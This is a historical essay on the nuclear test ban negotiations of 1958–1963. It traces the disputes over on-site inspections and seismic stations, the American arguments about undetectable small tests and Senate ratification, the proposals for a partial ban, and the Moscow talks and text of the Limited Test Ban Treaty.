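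They met again on 7 November. By Dean's account, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three inspections, and reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean replied that "small" meant eight to ten. Kuznetsov said the Soviet Union would never agree to anything like that, and Dean thought there could not "possibly be any misunderstanding".

Foster gave the conference a different account on 11 March, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*. He agreed that Dean had mentioned a small number of inspections on 30 October without giving a figure, and had said eight to ten on 7 November. But in Foster's version, Kuznetsov rejected all inspections at both meetings. The accounts disagree about whether the Soviet side had already returned to two or three inspections before Khrushchev's December letter. If Dean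 remembered correctly, that figure came from Kuznetsov, and the Soviet government may later have confused its own proposal with an American one.

Alexander Akalovsky, the American interpreter, was at both meetings and supported Dean's claim that he had never mentioned so small a number. But according to Burr and Montford, no American record of the October conversation exists. The American case therefore depends on the memories of two members of the same delegation, and Dean wrote his letter almost four months after the conversation, when he already knew the Soviet accusation. Notes taken that day might have shown whether Dean gave a figure or only said "small". The Soviet government had offered three inspections in 1960, so a Soviet diplomat could easily have taken a small number to mean about three.

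Dean had also spoken carelessly in public before. Arriving at the Geneva airport in July 1962, he reportedly said that international stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. The State Department corrected him the same day, according to the Office of the Historian. After that, Soviet officials could reasonably have believed that he might hint at more than his instructions allowed.

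The November meeting is harder to reconcile with Khrushchev's version. Foster said that after it a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev asked Akalovsky to confirm the number of inspections, repeating "eight to ten", and Akalovsky said this was right. This was Roland Timerbaev, who later helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the introduction to his *On Libya Antimissile defense* (2023). If Foster's account is accurate, the Soviet mission knew the American figure six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy. In that case, either the correction did not reach Khrushchev or he chose to rely on the earlier conversation. Soviet records might show which, but an American record of 30 October would not.

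Foster told the conference that there might have been a misunderstanding and that, if so, the United States deeply regretted it. By then the misunderstanding had probably done some damage. Khrushchev had presented his offer as an acceptance of American terms, and the Americans had answered by asking for three or four times as many inspections. Goodby thought Khrushchev "had been burned" over this and was reassured in June 1963 when he heard Kennedy himself promise to stop atmospheric tests. But Khrushchev had offered three inspections in 1960 without any hint from Dean, so the misunderstanding is not needed to explain the number.

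### Unmanned seismic stations

Unmanned seismic stations seemed to offer a way round the fear of spies, because a sealed automatic seismometer would record earthquakes and explosions inside the Soviet Union without foreign staff. Scientists discussed the idea in London in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of international meetings on science and world affairs. Khrushchev called it "a sort of mechanical control without men". He offered to allow two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and others near its borders.

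The two governments could not agree on whose idea this was. Khrushchev attributed it to the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney, and was encouraged that prominent American scientists had approved it. Kennedy also credited Bullard and Penney in October, but in December he wrote that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the Americans who signed the Pugwash statement had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist.

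American officials replied that the proposed stations would help but could not replace inspections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Mikoyan on 30 November that he did not believe the stations alone could distinguish tests from earthquakes, though he would welcome Soviet evidence that they could. Kennedy had already written that his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations, and that some events would still be doubtful.

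The stations' locations mattered as much as their number. Khrushchev's December letter suggested three sites, but Kennedy objected that all of them were outside the most active earthquake areas, contrary to Khrushchev's September proposal. Stations at those sites would help detect events but would help less in distinguishing which were earthquakes. Kennedy wanted several stations near Kamchatka in the far east and several near Tashkent in Central Asia. He suggested that others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number on Soviet soil.

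He also wanted American or international observers to visit the stations occasionally and set up portable seismometers beside the sealed ones. This would have let them check the recordings, but it also meant that using the stations would not keep foreigners out entirely. Khrushchev had accepted in December that foreign personnel could have some role in running the stations, and on 7 January he agreed to move two of the three sites.

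The two sides made more progress on seismic stations than on inspections. Goodby took a National Geographic map to the Soviet mission and marked where the United States wanted its stations, and the Soviet diplomats did the same. The Office of the Historian lists papers from the January talks on the background noise at proposed sites, which determines how weak a signal a seismometer can pick up. That spring Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that the difference over the stations seemed "fairly narrow", according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

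### Safeguards against spying

Kennedy also tried to answer the espionage objection. He wrote in December that the United States would accept any reasonable precautions on the way to an inspection site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could search it freely. He thought the governments could also find some arrangement if the area contained a secret defence installation. The detailed American terms of February 1963 took the same approach.

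Khrushchev's letter had implied that inspections would be limited to earthquake areas, but Kennedy would not agree to this. He argued that an unidentified event in a region that normally has no earthquakes would be especially suspicious, and that the Soviet Union should have the same right to inspect one in the United States. This was a sound technical argument, but it meant that no part of the Soviet Union could be closed to inspectors in advance. The safeguards could limit what inspectors saw, but the Soviet government would still have to admit them to places it had not chosen.

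Khrushchev told Trevelyan on 6 March 1963 that he "would add not a single one" to his offer. In their message that spring, Kennedy and Macmillan wrote that the gap between three inspections and seven "should not be impossible to resolve", although it came from "two different lines of reasoning". In April, the British and American ambassadors took Khrushchev a new proposal on inspections, but his first response was discouraging, according to the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* in Papers Past.

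On 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev again accused the West of wanting inspections to gather intelligence, and proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Some Soviet weapons scientists had favoured such a treaty for years. The physicist Adamskii, of the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory, has described how he and his colleagues, worried about fallout, urged Soviet leaders to pursue one.

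When the Western negotiators arrived in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer and refused even one inspection. They again offered safeguards against espionage, but he compared the negotiators to a cat that promised to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon alone, as Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003).

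## The American case that no number of inspections was enough

A group of American scientists, officials and senators thought seven inspections a year were far too few, although Khrushchev considered seven too many. In 1959 McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had doubted that even 100 would be enough. The best-known opponent of a comprehensive ban was the physicist Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the country's two nuclear weapons laboratories. McCone shared many of Teller's doubts, as did Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the commission before him until 1958, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services.

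Opponents of a comprehensive ban disagreed about a ban limited to atmospheric tests. McCone (1963), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted that he had favoured one since 1959, while Strauss was unhappy even with that. But they generally argued that inspectors could not catch small underground tests, and that the United States needed to go on testing anyway. Better inspection might have answered the first objection, but it could not satisfy anyone who wanted to keep testing.

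In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told McNamara that they were "not opposed to the concept of a fully effective test ban". In the same memorandum they wrote that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology "only through an energetic test program in all environments". These positions are hard to reconcile, because a fully effective ban would have ended the American test programme too.

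### Tests too small to catch

Teller set out his objections to the State Department in September 1958, a month before the talks opened. According to Burr and Montford, he pointed to "loopholes" in the monitoring network the Geneva experts had just designed, especially for small explosions, and argued that a tester could also muffle the seismic signal. In August, Carson Mark of Los Alamos, the other weapons laboratory, had disagreed about the muffling. Teller wanted any treaty to leave out tests "that could not be detected by the system".

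The following July, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the United States would have to inspect every Soviet seismic event equivalent to half a kiloton, or about 1,715 a year, to have more than a negligible chance of identifying one test in a series below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". But Kistiakowsky was using the American estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which later turned out to be much too high. In March 1960 he told Eisenhower that a "reasonable number" of inspections would give any violator "a real risk of getting caught". By then the United States was proposing to ban underground tests only above about 20 kilotons.

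Some critics doubted that an inspection would succeed even if the team went to the right place. Harold Brown, who advised the American delegation and soon became director of Livermore, wrote to McCone in December 1959 that the chance of a successful on-site inspection was "very small". General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made a similar point to Kennedy in February 1963. McCone's notes, published by the Office of the Historian, list Taylor's doubts about the signals, the area, finding the spot and reaching a conclusion. An inspection could fail at any of these stages, and a larger quota would not help much if most inspections failed.

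Supporters of the ban accepted that some tests could escape detection. When McCone asked Foster on 6 February how large an explosion the Soviet Union could set off without a reasonable prospect of detection, Foster said one kiloton in granite, two in limestone and 10 to 20 in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. He added that a test of that size in tuff, 1,000 feet down, would make the ground above it sink, which aerial surveillance might detect. Twelve days later Kennedy asked the same question, and McNamara and Wiesner also answered 10 or 20 kilotons.

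The two sides disagreed more about whether the Soviet Union could hide a whole series of tests. Foster's staff thought it could not. McCone believed it could escape detection by planning carefully and using several test sites, though he gave no calculation. This mattered because a new weapon took many tests. According to McCone's record of the conversation with Foster, in the Office of the Historian volumes, Livermore had a fusion device that would need six or eight more tests to become even a weapon "of limited effectiveness", and a substantial programme after that. If Foster's staff were right, the Soviet Union could not have hidden a programme of that size.

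The Chiefs also objected that the draft treaty had dropped the 1960 threshold, below which underground tests would have been allowed. With a threshold, the United States could legally carry out the small tests it feared the Soviet Union would carry out in secret. The Chiefs said they would oppose any treaty without one.

Foster replied to Taylor on 17 April 1963 that the lack of a threshold was an advantage. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 17, among members of Committee of Principals*, he said that Soviet planners would have to be extremely cautious because they could not know exactly what the West could detect, and that the United States could inspect an event of any magnitude. The right to inspect would not help against a test too weak to register, because inspectors would have no recorded event to investigate. Uncertainty might still deter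 such a test, but only if Soviet planners thought their estimate of Western instruments could be badly wrong.

### What secret tests could achieve

The Chiefs thought small tests could produce important weapons. In their April memorandum they wrote that the Soviet Union could use secret underground tests to develop most of the components for new tactical weapons, for use on land and under water, and for defences against long-range missiles. They believed that war would become less likely if the United States was the first to have an effective missile defence, but that the Soviet Union could put much more military pressure on the West if it alone had one.

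Bethe's panel had accepted part of this argument in March 1958. It concluded that a system of monitoring stations, on-site inspections and overflights could stop the Soviet Union from significantly improving its weapons in secret without a great risk of detection, "except for small yields". So the dispute was partly about how much small weapons mattered. Bethe told Herter that November that better small weapons were possible but not critically important, because the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". Teller disagreed. Livermore was especially interested in small weapons, and Teller pointed out that Americans did not know what the Soviet Union had done in this range. The Chiefs were still uncertain about this in 1963, because the United States could not detect and analyse low-yield Soviet tests.

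Other officials were less worried about missile defence. In April 1962 a group of intelligence and political-military analysts thought a new series of atmospheric tests could help the Soviet Union make "solid progress" on missile defence, but that it would not have the resources to protect more than key centres such as Moscow. The United States could respond with decoys. If a full series of open tests was unlikely to produce a breakthrough, a few small secret ones would probably have achieved even less.

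### A ban that bound only one side

McCone's main objection in February 1963 was that the treaty would stop American weapons from improving "without guarantee that the Soviets would likewise stop". If the Soviet Union cheated, the ban would restrain only the United States, because an American president could hardly hide a test programme from Congress and the press. The Soviet government could hide one more easily, since it controlled its newspapers and much of its territory was closed to foreigners.

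A government could also prepare for tests without conducting any. McCone noted that the proposed treaty gave inspectors no access to laboratories or testing areas, where they might find signs of a coming series. The Soviet return to testing at a day's notice in 1961 made this a reasonable worry. In response, the Atomic Energy Commission drew up a plan in February 1963 to keep the laboratories strong and the test sites in Nevada and the Pacific ready during a ban. Foster remarked in April that officials had once said the laboratories could not stay active without tests and were now saying the opposite.

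The Chiefs also doubted that proof of cheating would lead to action. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they listed what the United States would need before it could leave a treaty, unless the violation was flagrant:

- agreement among its own experts that a violation had occurred
- evidence clear and usable enough to convince world opinion
- proof that the violation affected American security enough to justify leaving, despite pressure from friendly and neutral countries to overlook it

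They were writing about a limited ban and cited the American response to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests that June as an example of the difficulty. The same problem would have arisen with underground tests, where the evidence was usually weaker. A larger inspection quota might have produced better evidence, but it would not have made allies any more willing to act on it.

The moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which had no inspectors, had already left the United States unsure whether the Soviet Union was testing. In April 1961 Allen Dulles told Kennedy that it would be "a matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a low-yield Soviet test. By the summer some in the military were alleging that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, and nobody could confirm the claim or rule it out. Even without evidence of cheating, many scientists and defence officials thought the United States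 had to move forward with testing "because we don't know what others will do".

### Whether the United States needed more tests

The Chiefs had opposed an end to testing since before the talks began. In 1958 they wrote, in a document in the ICAAD archive, that stopping tests would be to the "distinct" disadvantage of the United States unless a wider agreement also stopped weapons production and provided effective inspection. Bethe's panel reached nearly the opposite conclusion based on the American lead, although it conceded that some smaller, lighter and "clean" (low-fallout) weapons would not have reached their best performance by the time testing stopped.

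In an undated rebuttal, also in the ICAAD archive, the Defense Department rejected as "untenable" the view that the Soviet Union had more to learn from tests of weapons effects than the United States did. But it admitted that it had not had time to prepare the system-by-system comparison the panel wanted. Five years later the Chiefs complained that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the critical factors comprehensively.

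In the summer of 1961 Kennedy asked a panel under the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the United States should resume testing. The panel saw no urgent need. It thought the country would keep "a degree of technological superiority" for some time without tests, but it could not say whether the Soviet Union was cheating. It concluded that the decision would have to rest on political and military considerations. The Joint Chiefs strongly criticised the report.

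McNamara had argued in May 1961 that new tests would make American weapons cheaper and more effective. By July 1962, with American tests under way again, he was advising Kennedy that a comprehensive ban was "likely to be to the advantage of the United States". American designers would lose the chance to improve their weapons, but so would Soviet designers, who were behind.

This was partly why McNamara judged in April 1963 that the United States faced more risk without a treaty than with one. The Chiefs asked whether the Soviet Union could gain by cheating, while McNamara also asked what it could gain by testing openly if there was no ban. His comparison was the better way to judge the treaty, but the answer depended on how far ahead the United States was. The Chiefs said the Soviet Union led in very high-yield weapons, having tested 34 large devices in its latest series alone, and knew more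 about the effects of high-altitude explosions.

McCone also doubted that a ban would stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because he expected France and China to stay outside it. Neither country signed even the limited treaty. That February, analysts at Foster's agency conceded that a ban would not be a significant obstacle to proliferation by itself, but they thought it would improve the chances of other measures.

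The Atomic Energy Commission's position was less consistent by 1963. Its new chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wanted a treaty to allow each country five or six explosions a year, each up to about 50 kilotons, for projects such as digging canals. The Commission would not show the devices to Soviet inspectors. Wiesner pointed out that it made little sense to accept Soviet explosions of this size while worrying about small secret tests. McCone agreed that the United States could not have both the programme of explosions and a test ban.

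### The Senate and the two-thirds rule

The American constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 could defeat one if all 100 voted. Opponents could therefore block a test ban by persuading 34 senators that its safeguards were too weak, without proving that the Soviet Union could hide a useful series of tests. Supporters could not promise that inspectors would catch every test.

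Some senators set a standard that hardly any treaty could meet. Conservative Republicans had demanded an ironclad system under Eisenhower, and by early 1963 conservatives in both parties were attacking Kennedy's terms. The U.S. Senate's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* quotes the presiding senator at a hearing with Rusk that March as saying that arms control measures "must assuredly promote and not risk the security of this Nation". Taken literally, this rules out any treaty that carries a risk, even if having no treaty is more dangerous.

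The Chiefs' views carried weight because senators could call them to testify. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition would have doomed a treaty. In June 1963 Kennedy's advisers were reluctant to publish their latest draft of a comprehensive ban because they feared a "head-on collision" if the Chiefs criticised it before Congress. The Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, led by Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, was already calling officials to testify that spring. Rusk complained that the president could not speak to Congress through "a debate among people who worked for him".

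The administration also kept some of its best evidence secret. In April, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the administration could publish a comparison of American and Soviet nuclear weapons programmes, which would have shown the American lead. McCone called the subject extremely sensitive. He wrote in the *Memorandum for the Record* (Office of the Historian, 1963) that he feared even a declassified summary would lead to questions requiring further disclosures.

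This pressure also affected the negotiations. Kennedy wrote to Macmillan on July 27, 1962, that he could not yet defend a particular number of inspections against neutral countries on one side and "critics of all test ban proposals" on the other. In a March 1963 letter published by the Office of the Historian, Macmillan told Kennedy that if the West offered five inspections and Khrushchev refused, it would be "very bad politically for you, although not so much for me". Kennedy was privately willing to accept five, but a public offer would have given his critics a concession to attack even if it produced no treaty.

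Predictions about the Senate differed. Frank Church, a Democratic senator from Idaho who wanted a treaty quickly, told Harvard students in March 1963 that the Senate probably would not approve one that year. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*, he attributed the opposition to strategic concerns rather than disagreement about how much inspection was needed. Many senators hoped that further tests would bring a decisive breakthrough. If he was right, a larger inspection quota would have won over few of them.

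Foster was more optimistic. In June he said that "it would be tough" but that a treaty could pass (Meisler, 1963, *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact*). He had reason to sound confident, since he ran the agency responsible for the negotiations. Church's pessimism is more telling because he also supported a ban, although he was speaking three months earlier.

Neither man gave a count of votes, and neither was asked about a treaty with a quota of three or five. The nearest figures are for the limited ban, on which officials at the end of July expected at least 80 votes in favour and a hard core of about 20 against, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. A comprehensive treaty would therefore have failed in a full Senate if 14 more senators had joined those 20. The Chiefs, who accepted the limited treaty in August on certain conditions, might well have persuaded that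 many by testifying against a comprehensive one.

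## The case for banning only tests that could be monitored from outside

The three governments needed inspectors only for underground tests. They could detect most other tests from their own territory, from allied countries or from the open sea, so they could ban those tests without settling the dispute over inspections. American officials discussed such a ban in 1958, and the United States and Britain proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time, but in July 1963 it accepted terms close to those of 1962.

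### The first proposals, 1958–59

In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission suggested two ways to reduce fallout without ending tests. The United States and the Soviet Union could each limit the fallout they released to the equivalent of one megaton a year, or they could ban all fallout beyond the test site and allow underground tests. State Department officials objected that this would look like a retreat from earlier Western proposals to suspend all testing. Dulles thought that without a more radical step the United States would stand alone "as a militaristic nation in world opinion", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

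Senator Albert Gore took a similar idea to Eisenhower that November. He wanted the United States to stop atmospheric tests for three years whatever the Soviet Union did, and to negotiate a treaty on those tests alone, according to a note published with the *Memorandum From the Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Greene)*.

Within the government, McCone argued for a limited ban. On 30 January 1959, when new test data had just cast doubt on the experts' seismic estimates, he proposed to Dulles that the United States ban atmospheric tests and leave underground tests unrestricted until the verification problems were solved. He set out the plan three days later in *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles*. He thought a control system for the atmosphere could be "relatively simple, and acceptably dependable". He would also have allowed tests in outer space, because the United States could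 not reliably detect them either. Meanwhile, the nuclear powers would conduct special underground tests in different kinds of rock and share the data, since every American underground test so far had been in the volcanic tuff of Nevada.

Under McCone's plan, a treaty would cover the tests the parties could already monitor and would expand as their instruments improved. The plan would also let his agency keep testing, which he thought the United States needed to do.

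Dulles replied that the plan was politically impossible. He thought the United States had to keep proposing a full ban even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept Western terms. Otherwise the Soviet Union could break off the talks and leave the Americans "bearing the entire blame", as Burr and Montford quote him. He worried about how the plan would look but had no great objection to its content. Less than two weeks later he was drafting something similar, in case the talks collapsed over the Soviet veto. In his version, the United States would simply declare that it would stop atmospheric tests and hoped the Soviet Union would do the same. According to Greene, who took down the wording by telephone, Dulles wanted a course of action that "will not require controls".

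The government turned McCone down at first. Herter explained in *Letter From Herter to McCone* that the priority was to keep up the pressure on the Soviet Union over the main political issues. But by early April, Eisenhower had approved an atmospheric ban as a fallback, according to *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*.

Macmillan's objection, that new nuclear states could develop weapons through underground tests, was harder to answer. According to the Office of the Historian, he suggested in April that the West add a temporary moratorium on tests underground and in space while negotiations continued. This would have met his objection for a while, but the West would have had no way to check that the Soviet Union was also observing the moratorium.

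Eisenhower made the offer public that month without the moratorium. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1959), he proposed that if the Soviet Union would not give up its veto, the three powers start by banning tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. He chose this height because the Geneva experts had agreed on controls up to that point. These controls would not need "automatic on-site inspection", which had been the main obstacle.

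Khrushchev refused on 23 April and insisted on banning all tests. In a second letter, dated 5 May, Eisenhower (1959) repeated the offer and proposed to extend the ban to other tests "as rapidly as corresponding measures of control" could be added. Khrushchev objected that a partial ban would let the arms race continue underground, an argument he developed more fully in 1962.

### A threshold for underground tests

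In February 1960 the United States made a new proposal to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and at high altitude, as well as underground tests above magnitude 4.75, the level at which officials thought they could monitor them adequately. Technical talks with Soviet scientists had recently ended in "a minimum of agreement", according to a White House *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1960). McCone had suggested a threshold in December. Harold Brown had been thinking of a much higher one, of 100 or 150 kilotons.

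The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that the three powers also suspended smaller underground tests during a joint research programme. McCone and the Defense Department objected to a moratorium without controls, but Eisenhower accepted one for a year. The leaders still had to settle the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections at the Paris summit, which collapsed after the U-2 incident.

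This was probably the closest the powers came to an agreement before 1963, but the threshold did not avoid the problem of inspection. The United States still wanted about 20 inspections a year above magnitude 4.75, and below it each side would have had to trust the other to observe the moratorium. The parties could also have disagreed about whether an explosion exceeded the threshold. Magnitude depends on the surrounding rock as well as the yield, so a country could have tested a larger bomb in soft rock and stayed below the limit. A ban on all atmospheric explosions requires no such measurement.

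### Monitoring without control posts

The 1959 offer had involved an international control system. In 1961, *Memorandum From the Ambassador to the Soviet Union (Thompson)* suggested renewing it with as few control posts as possible. Thompson thought two might be enough, one of them on the Chinese border. The American delegation in Geneva was also willing to repeat the old offer for "readily policed environments such as atmosphere and ocean", according to a cable published by the State Department. But it advised against presenting a treaty text, which might compete with the comprehensive draft the West had put forward in April.

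Events that autumn made this advice out of date. On 3 September, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and Macmillan, in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, offered to ban atmospheric tests without requiring any control posts. They would rely instead on "existing means of detection, which they believe to be adequate".

The first Soviet test had just given them some reason for confidence, because American acoustic sensors had picked it up almost as soon as it happened. But other instruments had not yet registered anything, and analysts could only guess that the yield was about 150 kilotons. Burr and Montford elsewhere give it as 100. The network was better at detecting a large explosion than at measuring it, but detection was enough for a treaty that banned atmospheric explosions of every size.

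Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September, according to a note in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The offer would have stopped the series of atmospheric tests he had under way while leaving the United States free to test underground, which it began doing on 15 September.

The Soviet proposal of November 1961 also relied on national monitoring and added outer space and the sea to the ban on atmospheric tests. From then on, the two sides mostly agreed about how to monitor these three environments but disagreed about what should happen underground in the meantime.

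| Date | Proposed by | Tests to be banned | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | United States and Britain | Atmosphere, up to 50 km | Allowed |
| February 1960 | United States | Atmosphere, under water, high altitude | Banned above magnitude 4.75 |
| September 1961 | United States and Britain | Atmosphere | Allowed |
| November 1961 | Soviet Union | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | Indefinite moratorium |
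| August 1962 | United States and Britain | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | Allowed |
| September 1962 | Soviet Union | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | Five-year moratorium |
| July 1963 | Soviet Union | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | Allowed |

James Goodby and his colleague Thomas Pickering wrote most of the Western draft of August 1962. Goodby had decided early that year that a comprehensive treaty was unlikely, so he planned both a comprehensive treaty and a limited one. He recalled in the ADST interviews that the texts went through five drafts with the British before the Defense Department saw them. Other governments were also considering a limited ban. According to records published by the United Nations, a delegate at the Geneva disarmament conference promoted a Brazilian proposal for "outlawing at least tests in the atmosphere and in outer space".

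By then McNamara also strongly supported the limited ban. He told Kennedy in July 1962 that it would let the United States continue underground tests without worrying about Soviet cheating.

The two drafts went to the Soviet delegation on 27 August. Kennedy and Macmillan (1962), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, still called a "guaranteed end to all nuclear testing" their fundamental objective, but offered the partial ban "without inspection", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear Tests*. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both drafts. In October Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they seemed to agree about the three environments and should try to have a treaty by 1 January 1963.

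### What had changed by July 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered a test ban in the three environments and no longer asked for a moratorium on underground tests. "We have made this proposal before", he told his audience in East Berlin, and he blamed the West for insisting on large-scale inspection. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, from General Taylor's papers, quotes the speech. Khrushchev's account was misleading, because the earlier Soviet proposals had included a moratorium and the Western offers of a limited ban in 1961 and 1962 had not required inspection.

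By July 1963, the politics had changed much more than the means of monitoring. The West had said almost two years earlier that its instruments were adequate for monitoring tests in the atmosphere. Talks on a comprehensive ban were now deadlocked, and the American and Soviet governments both wanted to reduce tensions after the Cuban missile crisis. The CIA thought the Soviet Union also hoped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, put China at a disadvantage, and make Europe calm enough to allow cuts in defence spending.

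Khrushchev also had less need for atmospheric tests. The two sides had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and in July he told the Western negotiators that further testing was hardly necessary.

On 10 June, Kennedy had made a limited ban easier to accept by promising that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not ("We will not be the first to resume", as quoted by the Office of the Historian). According to the memorandum in Taylor's papers, he made the promise partly because American officials expected a new Soviet test series soon and could not have their own ready until the summer of 1964.

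Dulles's old objection no longer applied, because nobody could accuse the United States of sabotaging the talks if it accepted a Soviet offer. Khrushchev still held to his own objection, saying on 15 July that the treaty would not stop the arms race and would only satisfy the public that nobody would contaminate the atmosphere further. But he no longer used this to refuse the treaty, and instead argued for signing other agreements as well.

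Nobody had answered Macmillan's objection. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, told Khrushchev that "no country could acquire nuclear capability without atmospheric testing", but some of Kennedy's advisers knew that a country could also develop weapons by testing underground, at greater cost. They doubted that the treaty would do much to stop the spread of weapons but "believed it was worth a try". Kennedy hinted to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the United States might offer France help that would make tests in the three environments unnecessary. De Gaulle refused because he expected the help to come with limits on how France could use its weapons.

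Expectations in Washington had been low before Khrushchev's speech. At a meeting on 13 June, Thompson had to bring up the partial ban himself, and the Defense Department preferred an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. Harriman said he had always thought of the test ban as "merely a star on the stage of events". A day or so later, Khrushchev mentioned a partial ban to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, who told the Americans. On 9 July Taylor again questioned whether an atmospheric ban would help the United States, but Kennedy told him the issue was settled.

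### The Moscow talks

The talks opened on 15 July with a meeting of more than three hours in Khrushchev's Kremlin office. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev now refused all inspections but would still accept unmanned seismic stations, and that he was ready to sign a ban in three environments, which "involved no inspection". Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, said that their governments preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept the limited one as a first step.

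They also suggested that scientists from the three countries meet to discuss how to identify underground tests. Four Western scientists had come to Moscow for this purpose, but Khrushchev thought such a discussion would be only a "polite exchange of views". Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, told Kimball and Boese that the Americans tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew and got no answer.

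Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, took over the next day. The Soviet draft had mentioned France, but Khrushchev had already agreed to remove the reference because the French were not at the talks. He reserved the right to reconsider the Soviet position if France kept testing. The negotiators then had three main disagreements to settle.

The Soviet Union also wanted NATO and the Warsaw Pact to sign a non-aggression pact, and on 18 July Gromyko asked for it to be signed at the same time as the test ban. According to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman replied that he could not negotiate for the other members of NATO and offered to mention the subject in the final communiqué. The next day Gromyko called the pact "the main difficulty" in the talks, but the Soviet Union later settled for a mention in the communiqué.

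The negotiators also disagreed about nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. The Western draft allowed them if all three original parties consented. According to Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Gromyko objected that the treaty already left out underground explosions and that a second exception would make it look weak. Hailsham pointed out that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests, so it would have allowed peaceful explosions anyway. Harriman did not want to disappoint Americans who had high hopes for the technology, or to lose votes in the Senate.

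He cared more about a right to withdraw from the treaty, which Gromyko did not want at all. On 17 July Gromyko still wanted the West to drop both provisions, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Two days later Harriman offered to drop the provision on peaceful explosions if the Soviet Union accepted an American version of the withdrawal clause. The two sides took three more days to settle the wording.

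Goodby later said the Soviet Union had accepted his 1962 draft "with very minor changes". This is broadly true of the ban itself, but the negotiators removed the article on peaceful explosions and rewrote the one on withdrawal.

### The text of the treaty

Article I bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The State Department's account, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, quotes George Ball, then Acting Secretary of State, explaining to Kennedy that the second phrase covered peaceful explosions because it was difficult to tell them from weapon tests without additional controls. Gromyko had given a different reason in Moscow, but the wider ban was also easier to monitor, because an observer had to show only that a nuclear explosion had happened, not its purpose.

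The broad wording also worried officials in Washington because it might seem to forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Rusk asked Harriman to establish informally with Gromyko that the treaty and self-defence were "two very different subjects".

Article I also bans an explosion in any other environment if it causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. In practice this means an underground test that vents (leaks radioactive material through the surface). The clause came from the Western draft, and Gromyko accepted it on 16 July without argument. It resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's 1958 idea, but the limit is the national border instead of the edge of the test site.

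The clause moves the limit to where other countries can check it, by collecting air samples outside the testing country and looking for fresh debris. But it does not set a minimum amount of debris or provide a way to settle disputes. An underground test of any yield is legal if its debris stays inside the country.

The parties also promise not to encourage or take part in banned explosions anywhere else, which bars them from helping another country test in the atmosphere.

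Under Article II, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union must call a conference on an amendment if a third of the parties ask for one. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including those three. Any one of them can therefore block an extension of the ban to underground tests. Article III opens the treaty to all states.

Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration and contains the withdrawal clause. Hailsham admitted that it was hard to discuss divorce when entering a marriage, but the Americans needed a way out in case China tested, and the Soviet Union had similar concerns about France. Harriman wanted to allow withdrawal only after a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments. Gromyko preferred "extraordinary circumstances" because he did not want the treaty to single out a possible violator. According to the State Department's *Telegram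 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Harriman hinted that the talks might break down over the withdrawal clause.

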